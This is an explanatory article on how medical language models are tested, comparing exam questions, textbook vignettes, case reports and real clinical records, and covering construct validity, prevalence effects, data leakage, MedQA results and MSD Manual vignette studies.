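# Testing medical AI on textbook and published cases versus real clinical records: what each can and cannot show

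## Where medical test cases come from and what a test can establish

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Doctors and patients now ask such models medical questions, and researchers test the models by giving them descriptions of patients. The model replies with a diagnosis, a plan of care or a differential diagnosis, which is a list, usually ranked, of conditions that could explain the findings. The researchers then compare the reply with an answer treated as correct. A fixed set of such cases with a scoring rule is called a benchmark.

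The meaning of a benchmark score depends a good deal on who wrote the patient descriptions and why. The six main sources of these descriptions are listed here from the farthest from patient care to the closest.

| Source | Who writes it, and when | Purpose | What drops out on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | Examiners, usually about an invented patient | To decide who may train or practise | Findings that the answer does not need |
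| Textbook vignette | Clinical experts, from real cases or older teaching material | To teach | Untypical findings and dead ends |
| Case report | The treating doctors, once they know the diagnosis | To tell colleagues about an instructive patient | Ordinary patients, and results that turned out not to matter |
| Clinicopathological conference (CPC) | Hospital doctors and an invited expert, once the hospital knows the diagnosis | To teach diagnostic reasoning | Patients who never got a firm diagnosis |
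| Past health records | Doctors, nurses, laboratories and billing staff, during care | To treat that patient and bill for it | Whatever nobody wrote down, and tests nobody ordered |
| Live patients | Nobody in advance | The patient wants help | People who decline, or whom the study's rules exclude |

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which supplied the English questions in the widely used benchmark MedQA, checks only that a graduate has the baseline knowledge to start treating people. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the SAT, which is only a proxy for how a student will do at college. Examiners have spent decades adjusting the licensing exam to what they observed in human candidates. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam also works as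 a proxy when a language model takes it.

Many exam questions are built around a vignette, a short written patient case prepared for teaching or testing, and textbooks print longer ones. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. Each vignette sets out the history, symptoms, examination and laboratory results in an orderly structure. Experts can write only a limited number of vignettes, and *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that a small set covers a narrow range of the ways real patients present. Some researchers instead draw real patients at random and rewrite each case as a vignette. This widens the range, but it brings in many near-identical common cases and can miss a rare and dangerous one. Researchers seldom check whether the finished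 set resembles the population in age, sex or symptoms.

A case report is a journal article about one patient. Several recent benchmarks consist of case reports, and *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) objects that doctors write them already knowing the diagnosis and that journals select them for their teaching or publication value. Selection affects which patients are in the test, while hindsight affects what is written about them. A doctor who writes up a patient after a biopsy has shown sarcoidosis, for example, knows which few of forty blood results to include. A clinicopathological conference (CPC) is a published teaching case in which an expert reasons aloud toward a diagnosis that the hospital then reveals. Hard cases of this sort have been used to test computer diagnosis since Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed them in 1959. Such cases need a definite diagnosis, and many ordinary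 hospital admissions end without one.

An electronic health record (EHR) is the store of notes, test results, orders and codes that a health service builds up while caring for a patient. It is not written for a reader who is trying to guess the diagnosis, and it often contains a lot of detail that is irrelevant to the decision at hand. Alaa and colleagues counted the medical concepts in MedQA vignettes and in hospital notes, and found far more in the notes. A study that uses records of care already given is retrospective. In such a study, the model cannot usefully ask for anything that the doctors did not ask for. If nobody ordered a scan, for example, there is no result to show. A prospective study, planned before its patients are seen, can avoid this limit, but it takes much more time and requires many more permissions.

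### Vignettes against charts, before AI

A 1990s experiment on doctors complicates any reading of the table as a ranking in which each source is a better measure than the one above it. Peabody and colleagues wanted to know how to measure the quality of a doctor's care, and their options were much the same as today's: written vignettes, patient charts, and a direct look at what happens in the consulting room.

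*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), published in JAMA, describes a 1997 trial in the primary care clinics of two Veterans Affairs medical centers. Twenty randomly chosen doctors each received unannounced visits from standardized patients, actors trained to present a particular illness. The actors presented eight cases covering four common conditions. After each visit, the actor filled in a structured report of what the doctor had done, and reviewers separately reviewed the chart of the same visit. The doctors also answered written vignettes that exactly matched the actors' cases. Each method produced 160 scores, one for each doctor on each case, all based on the same list of steps that a good doctor should take, drawn from national guidelines and local expert panels.

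The doctors took 76.2% of the steps according to the actors' reports, which served as the gold standard, 71.0% according to the vignettes, and 65.6% according to the charts. The order was the same for each of the four conditions, at both sites and at every level of training. UCSF (2004) reported almost the same results from a follow-up at four sites, with 73%, 68% and 63%.

So on average, about ten percentage points' worth of the care given during visits was never recorded in the chart. A model tested on records sees less than the doctor saw, which makes it unfair to count some of its errors against it. If the scorer also uses the chart to judge what the doctor did, the doctor's score will be too low.

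The result supports testing models on vignettes less strongly than it may appear to. Peabody and colleagues measured steps of care in common outpatient conditions, averaged over a group, and the same doctors answered the vignettes and saw the actors. They found a link between how human doctors performed on vignettes and how they performed with actors. A separate experiment is needed to test whether a language model's vignette score tracks its work with patients.

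### What a score can support

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that testers say it measures. The idea dates from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl on tests of things like personality, which can't be measured directly. A depression questionnaire might predict later diagnoses well and still be a poor measure of depression if it asked mostly about sleep and hardly about mood. "Clinical reasoning" in a language model is at least as hard to measure as depression.

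Alaa and colleagues ran a version of the needed experiment on MedQA. They took the correct answer to each question, either a drug or a diagnosis, and pulled ten progress notes from a large academic hospital in which the doctor's assessment and plan named that same drug or diagnosis. They then calculated how often a model that had got the exam question right also got the matching patients right:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question)

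If success on the exam carried over perfectly, α would be 1. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the notes, with an α of 0.29, so knowing that it had answered the exam question correctly was almost no help in predicting how it would do on the patient. Llama 3 scored 54% on MedQA and 48% on the notes, with an α of 0.56. Across the seven models in Alaa and colleagues' table, the correlation between exam and real-case scores is close to zero, though they describe it as modest.

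This is a proof of concept, and its numbers deserve little weight because the models are several generations old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two patients who share a diagnosis may have little else in common. The method is still useful because any hospital could repeat it on a current model without releasing any records.

Few benchmark builders attempt anything like it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects and found some evidence of construct validity for 53.4%, counting even an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also give an example of how an exam's purpose can distort a test. A mathematics competition that bans calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on it does not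 predict how a model handles large numbers. A medical vignette with the irrelevant findings removed has the same kind of defect.

A test has construct validity only for a particular claim, and writing on medical AI tends to mix several such claims together. It helps to distinguish five of them.

1. *The model knows medicine.* It can produce the facts that a doctor should know.
2. *It reasons well on complete information.* Given everything relevant about a patient, it reaches the right diagnosis or plan.
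3. *It is accurate on a given population*, say adults who come to one city's emergency departments. Testing this takes a fair sample of those people, and then external validation, meaning a further test on patients from another place or period.
4. *It helps clinicians.* Doctors who have the model do better than similar doctors who do not.
5. *It improves patients' health.* Patients treated with the model's help end up better off than they would have been.

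None of these claims follows from the one before it. The step from the third to the fourth has already failed at least once, although it looks the safest. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites randomized evidence that giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their clinical reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone had better diagnostic scores. Evidence for the fifth claim is scarcer still. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reviewed 789 clinical evaluations of language models and found that even those nominally about treatment widely used a guideline or an expert's opinion as the right answer, rather than what happened to treated patients.

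### The mix of patients and the answer key

Even people who work with accuracy figures can get the arithmetic wrong when they apply them to a population. Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags someone who has the disease, and specificity is the probability that it clears someone who does not. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 patients in two settings.

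| | 500 of 1,000 are ill | 20 of 1,000 are ill |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Ill patients missed | 50 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | about 16% |

In general, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who are ill:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

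The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients in each column, so a paper that reported only overall accuracy would give 90% for both settings. But in the second setting, five out of six alarms would be false.

A model that readily suggests rare conditions in its differential diagnoses will often be right in a collection of published cases, where rare conditions are plentiful, but mostly wrong in a general practice.

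The table also rests on the generous assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% when the patients change. Measured accuracy often changes with the mix of patients, which is called the spectrum effect. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain its cause in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases range from absent to severe, and a test's small errors are most likely to misclassify people near the dividing line. A study that compares plainly sick people with plainly well people includes hardly anyone near that line, so the test looks more accurate than it is. Their example is a pregnancy test that researchers try out at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either definitely pregnant or accompanying a friend.

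They also give the example of a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection, in a practice where 10% of patients with cold-like symptoms have one. One published study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. With those figures, a positive result in the doctor's practice means a 78% chance of infection. A second study tried the same test on the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. With those figures, a positive result in the same practice means a 50% chance of infection, which leaves the case for antibiotics uncertain. The results differ because the two studies tested different groups of people.

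It is hard to predict whether the selection of cases will raise or lower a language model's score. Textbook cases should be easier than real ones because the patients have typical symptoms, but case reports should be harder because they often describe patients who baffled several specialists. A score on published cases is therefore not always an overestimate. Selection also affects hospital records. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that local referral habits can remove some patients before a study starts, so a specialist center's records describe the patients other doctors chose to send there.

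Every score also depends on the reference diagnosis, which is the answer counted as correct. For an exam question, it is the examiners' key. For a case report or a CPC, it is the published diagnosis, often supported by a biopsy or genetic test. For records, it is usually the treating doctors' conclusion, recorded as a discharge diagnosis or billing code, and doctors are sometimes wrong. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* explains, for tuberculosis, that the choice of reference can change how well a test appears to work but not how well it actually works. A strict reference that tends to pick out the same patients as the test can raise the test's measured sensitivity.

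The same worry applies to models that read records. If the reference diagnosis comes from the doctors whose notes the model read, a high score may show only that the model can infer what the doctors thought. One remedy is to base the answer on what eventually happened to the patient, as *ClinEdge* (2026) does in its benchmark of difficult cases with medical images. That is a better standard, but it only works for illnesses that become clear over time.

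### Leakage

Leakage is any route by which a test's questions or answers reach a language model before or during the test. The resulting score means little, like that of a student who has already seen the exam paper. During the test, a model might find the answer through a web search or in a later note in the patient's record that names the diagnosis. Leakage before the test comes mostly from training data. Exam questions circulate on revision websites and case reports appear in open journals, so a model may well have been trained on them. Hospital records are mostly private and so less likely to be in the training data, which is one of the better arguments for using them.

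Developers rarely publish the full list of what they trained on, so testers look for leakage indirectly. They have three usual ways.

A case published after a model's training cut-off cannot have been in its main training data, so worse results on later cases may mean that the model had seen some of the earlier ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) gathers new cases every week from online medical communities, and 84% of the 38 models it covers did worse on cases from after their cut-off. The paper presents this as confirming a pervasive risk of contamination. That may be right, but the drop could have other causes. The paper also notes that medical knowledge changes, and a model with no knowledge of last year's guidelines would do worse on later cases even if it had never seen a test question. The later cases might also be harder. A safer use of the same idea is to keep replacing the test cases. *LiveClin*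 (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this by drawing on recent case reports and updating the set twice a year.

Testers can alter the questions to check whether a model depends on the exact form it may have seen. They reword the question, swap the answer options or remove them. *From Small to Large* (2026), for instance, withholds the options on 2,576 exam-style questions. Studies cited in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* found that models given only the options, without the question, still pick the right one more often than chance, and that scores fall when testers rewrite the items. Both results show that something other than medical reasoning contributes to the score, but not that it is memory, since the wording of the options can reveal the answer to a model that has never seen them, and a question without options is harder for anybody.

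The third way is to ask the model to reconstruct text that the tester has hidden. For VivaBench, a benchmark made from published case reports, *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of each report and asked for the second sentence word for word. Two automatic measures ranked the replies by similarity to the original, and people who read the closest 10% found no exact match. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorized whole reports, but they could still have remembered enough to spoil a test, such as a weak association between an unusual set of symptoms and the diagnosis in the title.

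A clean result on any one of these checks is therefore reassuring but not conclusive. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited 56 medical benchmarks and judged that 49 did nothing about leakage and that 37 were not diverse or representative enough. A language model scored the benchmarks first and three researchers corrected its scores, working only from public documents, so a few builders may have run checks they never reported.

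### How common each source is

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a JAMA review by Bedi and colleagues, sorted 519 evaluations from January 2022 to February 2024 and found that 5% used data from real patient care. The rest relied on exam questions, vignettes and questions that experts had made up. Most people quote the 5% figure, but the search ended before any of today's leading models existed, so it is best taken as describing the field's first two years.

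Even for that period, the share of papers using hospital data depends on which papers one counts. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years and found hospital data in 40% of them. Their longer window probably includes earlier models that researchers built specifically to process hospital notes, and more ambitious studies may be cited more often.

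Gong and colleagues counted benchmarks instead of studies. Of the 39 they found up to August 2025, they class 21 as testing knowledge, 15 as testing practice and 3 as mixed. Only four of the 15 practice benchmarks draw on hospital records or reports, judging by the sources the review lists. The practice group also includes a set of journal case reports, a set of conversations that physicians invented and the Swedish licensing exam, so its 38% share of the benchmarks is not the share built on real records.

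This also affects the review's main finding, a "knowledge-practice gap" between top scores of 84% to 90% on the first group and 45% to 69% on the second. The 45% comes from the journal case reports and the 60% from the invented conversations, and scoring methods differ between benchmarks. Harder tests did produce lower scores, but the gap is weak evidence of how performance on exams compares with performance on real clinical records.

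Counts from 2026 are less complete but suggest that records are still scarce in public benchmarks. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined individual queries in health benchmarks and found text copied from a health record in 0.6% of them (110 queries). Laboratory results appeared in 5.2%. Objective data of some kind appeared in 42.3%, but the largest share of it was readings from wearable devices, such as step counts and sleep logs.

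The mix of study types can be quite different within a single specialty. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, of which 14 were retrospective, 13 used vignettes or other simulations and 2 were prospective. Here too the label "retrospective" can mislead, since most of those studies used interview transcripts, diaries or questionnaires, and only four used hospital notes or admission narratives.

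The other weakness of record-based tests has been their small size, but that is starting to change. PhysicianBench, released in 2026, has 100 cases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* introduced EDBench-CP in November 2026. EDBench-CP has 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain, each with its heart tracing, and a group of physicians to compare the models with.

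## Exam questions and textbook cases: MedQA and the MSD Manual vignettes

MedQA was created before today's chatbots, when computer scientists wanted harder questions for programs that find answers by searching a library of documents. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, turned to medical licensing exams because many of the questions require several facts that rarely appear together in one textbook passage. They scraped the English questions from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites where students prepare for the USMLE. The questions came from real exams and mock tests, and anyone could read them online for free.

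After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues had 12,723 English questions. They released 10,178 for training models, 1,272 for tuning them and 1,273 for the final test. A "MedQA score" normally means the share of the 1,273 test questions that a model gets right. To stay within fair use under US copyright law, they shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random. This leaves four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%. In a random sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient and two asked for a fact without describing one.

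Here is an invented item in the same form:

> A 34-year-old woman has had palpitations and trouble sleeping for two months. She has lost 5 kg although she is eating more than usual. Her pulse is 112 per minute, her hands tremble and her eyes look prominent. The thyroid gland is evenly enlarged and not tender. Blood tests show a high level of thyroid hormone and almost no thyroid-stimulating hormone. Which of the following is the most likely cause of her symptoms?
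>
> A. Viral inflammation of the thyroid
>
> B. Antibodies that activate the receptor for thyroid-stimulating hormone
>
> C. A single overactive thyroid nodule
>
> D. Taking too much thyroid medication

The answer is B. The candidate has to recognize Graves' disease, an immune disorder, and then recall what causes it. She can also use the vignette to rule out the other options. Viral inflammation usually makes the gland tender, a single nodule would not enlarge it evenly, and thyroid pills would not make the eyes prominent. Real MedQA items often include an irrelevant detail or two, such as a relative's arthritis, but they also state the important findings as fact.

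### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The best program of 2020 scored 36.7%, barely above the 36.1% scored by a search tool that Jin and colleagues had adapted for medicine. *From Small to Large* collects most of the later figures in this table, and the April 2026 figure comes from Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard.

| Date | System | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large, trained on biomedical text | 36.7% |
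| 2022 | Best system tuned specifically for the test | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Codex, an OpenAI model built mainly for programming | 60.2% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model | 86.5% |
| April 2026 | o1, the leader on the Vals AI board | 96.5% |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% |

On the usual human scale, 60% is a pass and 87% is expert level, so models had reached expert level by 2023. Their scores also depend on the test set-up. GPT-4 scored 86.1% here but 71% in Alaa and colleagues' experiment.

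Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because the scores have saturated. The top model on its final leaderboard, o1, was released in 2024 and ranks above GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top three are within 0.15 percentage points of each other, or about two of the 1,273 questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) likewise describes MedQA as near its ceiling and no longer able to distinguish leading models. Much smaller models score almost as high. Qwen 3.5 9B, which a hospital could run on its own computers, scored 91.9%.

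Faults in the answer key probably account for part of the remaining gap to 100%. *From Small to Large* covers four benchmarks, and all twelve models in its main analysis got 107 of the 3,076 questions wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 audited those 107 and judged the key to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option in 65 of them. It found no such fault in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. No clinician has confirmed these verdicts, but some of the faults are obvious. For example, one of the 107 questions refers to a picture that the dataset does not include.

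### Had the models seen the questions?

The MedQA questions have been online since at least 2020, and Jin and colleagues published most of them as training material. Models have therefore almost certainly seen some of them in training, but the effect on their scores is much harder to estimate.

*From Small to Large* tested this in September 2026 on fourteen models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen but no Claude or Gemini model. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions normally. In a separate test, it saw only a question's four options and a hint about the kind of exam, and had to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the rebuilt question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%.

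Answer options can hint at the question, so recovering a quarter from four short phrases doesn't necessarily mean the models had seen the questions before. A medical student who had never seen the thyroid question above could guess from its options that it describes someone with an overactive thyroid and asks for the cause.

The study's follow-up checks suggest that most of the successful reconstructions could be inferred from the answer options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the accepted reconstructions. Both rated 107 of them as inferable in this way, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, the models were given the first half of each of 180 questions and tried to finish it word for word. Telling them which dataset the question came from made no difference to how close they got.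 So the reconstruction rate shows that the models are familiar with the material. It is consistent with exposure to the questions themselves but does not prove that exposure.

Even if every rebuilt question had appeared in the models' training data, that would explain only a small part of their high scores. On average, the twelve models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of those they could not. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 93.2% and 88.6%, respectively, and 89.8% overall. If it had done no better on the questions it could rebuild than on the others, its overall score would have been only 1.2 points lower.

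Even that small advantage may have nothing to do with memory, since an easy question is easier both to answer and to rebuild. The researchers tested this by comparing models on the same question. Models that could rebuild the question were no more likely, within the margin of error, to answer it correctly than models that could not (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference).

This is good evidence that the models are not simply looking up stored questions, but it does not rule out leakage. As with the reconstruction check on VivaBench, a model can fail to reproduce a text and still have learned enough from it to answer. The instructions also asked for a short question with no invented patient details, which would hide some of what a model remembered.

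Comparing MedQA with newer questions doesn't settle whether leakage raised the MedQA scores either. One of the four benchmarks consists of 303 questions that Medbullets has posted since April 2022, and every model scored lower on them than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. The newer questions may be harder, because they imitate later stages of the licensing exam. The older set also doesn't appear to have leaked more, since Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed about the same share of the newer questions (29%) as of the MedQA ones (30%).

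### What the answer options contribute

The same study found a much larger effect when the models had to answer without seeing the options. On the three benchmarks where this was possible, the twelve models' average fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and on MedQA alone it fell from 88.0% to 59.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna held up best but still dropped from 94.7% to 76.5% on MedQA. Google's MedGemma models, which are specialized for medicine, had the two largest drops overall, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

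Guessing accounts for part of the drop. A model that knew 59.3% of the MedQA answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 69% with the options visible. That leaves 18 or 19 points to explain. *From Small to Large* attributes the drop mainly to the loss of the options, which let a model eliminate implausible answers or recognize one it could not have produced. Exam candidates also use the options in these ways, but a doctor seeing a patient has no list of answers to choose from.

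But the exam writers meant these questions to be answered with the options visible. In one that Jin and colleagues print, the examinee must choose the indicated test for a 67-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day since he was 20. The correct answer is an abdominal ultrasound. With the options hidden, a doctor might well suggest a chest CT scan, since US guidelines recommend screening heavy smokers of that age for lung cancer. That would be sensible advice, but it would not match the answer key.

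The judge, again Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-text answer with the key. A veterinarian with training in pathology and pharmacology reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, so the matching seems reliable. The number of rejected answers that were still reasonable medicine is unknown, so the 31-point drop is best read as an upper limit on what the options contribute.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a milder change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced only the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was the correct answer in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to work step by step.

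| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The argument is that the patient is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons its way to the diagnosis should find that none of the remaining options fits. If its score falls, by this reasoning, it must have been relying on recognizing a familiar answer.

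The objection is that the altered question is harder for anyone. In the thyroid item, a candidate only has to find the antibodies more likely than the other three causes. Without that option, she has to be confident enough to reject viral inflammation, a nodule and an overdose of pills outright. The wording makes this harder, because the question is still which of the following is "most likely", and one of the three must be likelier than the other two. Almost a third of the altered questions failed the clinician's check, which supports this objection.

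Bedi and colleagues could have given the altered questions to doctors to see how far people's scores fall. They could also have replaced a wrong option with "None of the other answers", leaving the right answer available, so that any drop would come from the phrase itself. As it stands, the experiment shows that these models were less robust than their original scores suggested, but not how much of the drop came from memorized answers, elimination or a harder task.

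All six models faced the same change, so the differences between them are perhaps more informative than the drops themselves. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason at length before answering, lost much less than the other four. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions; the interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points. The larger drops also do not necessarily apply to the models of late 2026, most of which reason this way by default.

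### A patient with an opinion

An exam question reports the findings neutrally, whereas patients often arrive with a theory. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned all 1,273 MedQA test cases into conversations to see how much this matters. For each case, GPT-4o-mini picked the wrong option most likely to mislead, then played a patient convinced of it. In the thyroid case, the woman might insist that a virus was to blame and keep mentioning the cold she thinks started it. The simulated patient was told to keep the facts of the case but dwell on those that fit the theory. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose one of the four options. In a control version, the patient had no theory.

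| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, but 81% of its errors matched the patient's theory, compared with the third expected by chance. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant of the six models by this measure, the share was 47%.

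The simulated patients probably did usually provide the facts needed for a correct diagnosis, because o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was tested in the same kind of conversation and its score fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. Asking the other models to watch for bias in the patient's account was much less effective, raising GPT-4o's score by 2 points and slightly lowering Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

Zuo and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong, and they acknowledge that scores may have dropped more than they would in most real consultations. The simulated patients never wavered from their wrong theory, which was always one of the four answer options and therefore easy to agree with. In another respect the simulation was too easy, because the patients used textbook phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". That may be why the models' scores after talking with a neutral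 patient stayed within six points of their scores from reading the question directly. The six models are also old. The experiment is most useful for showing that every MedQA score depends on somebody having already turned the patient's story into a fair summary.

### The MSD Manual vignettes, stage by stage

A MedQA item gives the model all the information at once, while the teaching vignettes in the MSD Manual reveal it in steps, which is closer to how a doctor learns about a patient. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, have tested models on these vignettes in two studies. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested an early ChatGPT on 36 of them. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (April 2026), which shares three of its 17 authors with the first study, tested 21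 models on 29 vignettes.

Each vignette begins with the patient's history, symptoms and physical examination. From a list of conditions, the model first selects those the doctor cannot yet rule out (the differential diagnosis). It then selects which tests to order. After receiving test results, it selects the final diagnosis and then the treatment. All the questions, including some on general medical knowledge, are "select all that apply". The model has access to the whole conversation and moves on to the next stage even if it failed the last one, so a model that ordered the wrong tests still receives the results of the right ones.

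The researchers ran every vignette three times on each model, producing 16,254 responses. One medical student scored each response against the manual's answer key. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results describe a baseline rather than the best these models could do.

To sum up performance in one number, the study introduces the PrIME-LLM score. Picture five axes spreading from a central point at equal angles, one each for differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and the general questions. Mark the model's accuracy on each axis and join the marks. The score is the area of the resulting five-sided shape divided by the area for a perfect model. The shape consists of five triangles, and the angle at the center is the same in all of them, so it cancels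 out. With a₁ to a₅ standing for the five accuracies, in order around the plot:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Grok 4 and GPT-5 came top with 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last with 64%. Plain accuracy ran from 81% to 90%.

The formula only weakly rewards balanced performance and exposes weaknesses that an average hides, although these are the study's reasons for using the new score. If a model has the same accuracy a in all five areas, its score is a², so 80% everywhere becomes 64% even though the model is perfectly balanced. This squaring accounts for most of the gap between the two sets of figures. A less balanced model can also score slightly higher than a balanced one with the same average. A model with 50% accuracy in two neighboring areas and 100% in the other three also averages 80%, but its PrIME-LLM score is 65%. If the two weak areas are placed apart on the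 plot, the score drops to 60%, although the model's abilities are unchanged.

The PrIME-LLM score ranks the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does (a rank correlation of 0.98), but a score of 64% does not mean that a model got a third of the answers wrong.

More importantly, the models' performance differed by stage. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital system's announcement of the study, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The study itself describes the failure rate for differentials a little more cautiously, as "often exceeding 0.80".

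These two figures use different scoring rules. The failure rate counts a question as failed unless the model selects every correct option and no incorrect one. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD compares the results under both rules. The models scored around 75% on differentials and roughly 85% to 95% on final diagnosis and management when they could earn partial credit. Without it, they failed more than 80% of the differentials and up to 40% of the final diagnoses.

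Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model is especially likely to fail questions with many correct answers. Suppose a differential question lists six conditions, and a model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all six right is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, so it fails 82% of the time. The six conditions and the independence are illustrative assumptions, but the example shows that a model can fail more than 80% of such questions while judging three in four conditions correctly.

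Some of the gap remains when answers get partial credit. In the 2023 study, where Rao and colleagues gave a point for each correct decision, ChatGPT scored 60.3% on differentials and 76.9% on final diagnoses. Leakage does not obviously explain the difference, because although 34 of the 36 vignettes were online before ChatGPT's training cut-off, the answers to both kinds of question appear in the same online modules. The models are probably worse at these differential questions than at naming a diagnosis once the results are in. Doctors may be too, since they have less information at that point.

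### When a mismatch is a clinical error

The 2026 study attributes the gap to a flaw in how the models reason. On this view, they settle on a single answer too early, when a good clinician would keep several possibilities open. If so, most of their mistakes should be conditions they left out. The failure rate cannot show whether this is the case, because it counts missing and extra conditions the same way.

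In an invented case, a man has sudden chest pain, and the answer key lists heart attack, a tear in the aorta and a clot in the lung. A model fails the question if it leaves out the aortic tear or if it names all three and adds inflammation of the heart lining, but the two errors have quite different consequences for the patient. Leaving out the tear could cause his death, because the standard treatment for a heart attack includes drugs that make bleeding worse. Adding the inflammation would at worst prompt another look at an ECG he would have had anyway.

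The answer key also sets a sharp cutoff for which conditions can be ruled out, which medicine leaves vague. How unlikely a condition must be before a doctor can "rule it out" depends on how dangerous it is and how easily a test could settle the matter. Experts wrote the manual's cases and other experts reviewed them, but the cases are meant for teaching and so need a tidy list. Two competent doctors could easily disagree about whether the fifth condition belongs on it. This is less of a problem for final diagnosis questions, because by then the test results have usually ruled out all but one answer.

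A mismatch with the key is a clinical error when it would lead to worse care, such as failing to test for a dangerous condition or sending the patient for a risky procedure without good reason. Some of the models' failures must be of this kind, but we cannot tell how many from the published rates.

Low scores have misled researchers before. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* describes a February 2026 audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, in which Krohn-Grimberghe found and corrected more than twenty errors in the benchmark's calculators. GPT-5.2 scored 95% to 97% when given the calculator's specification, and Krohn-Grimberghe traced its remaining errors to faults in the reference answers.

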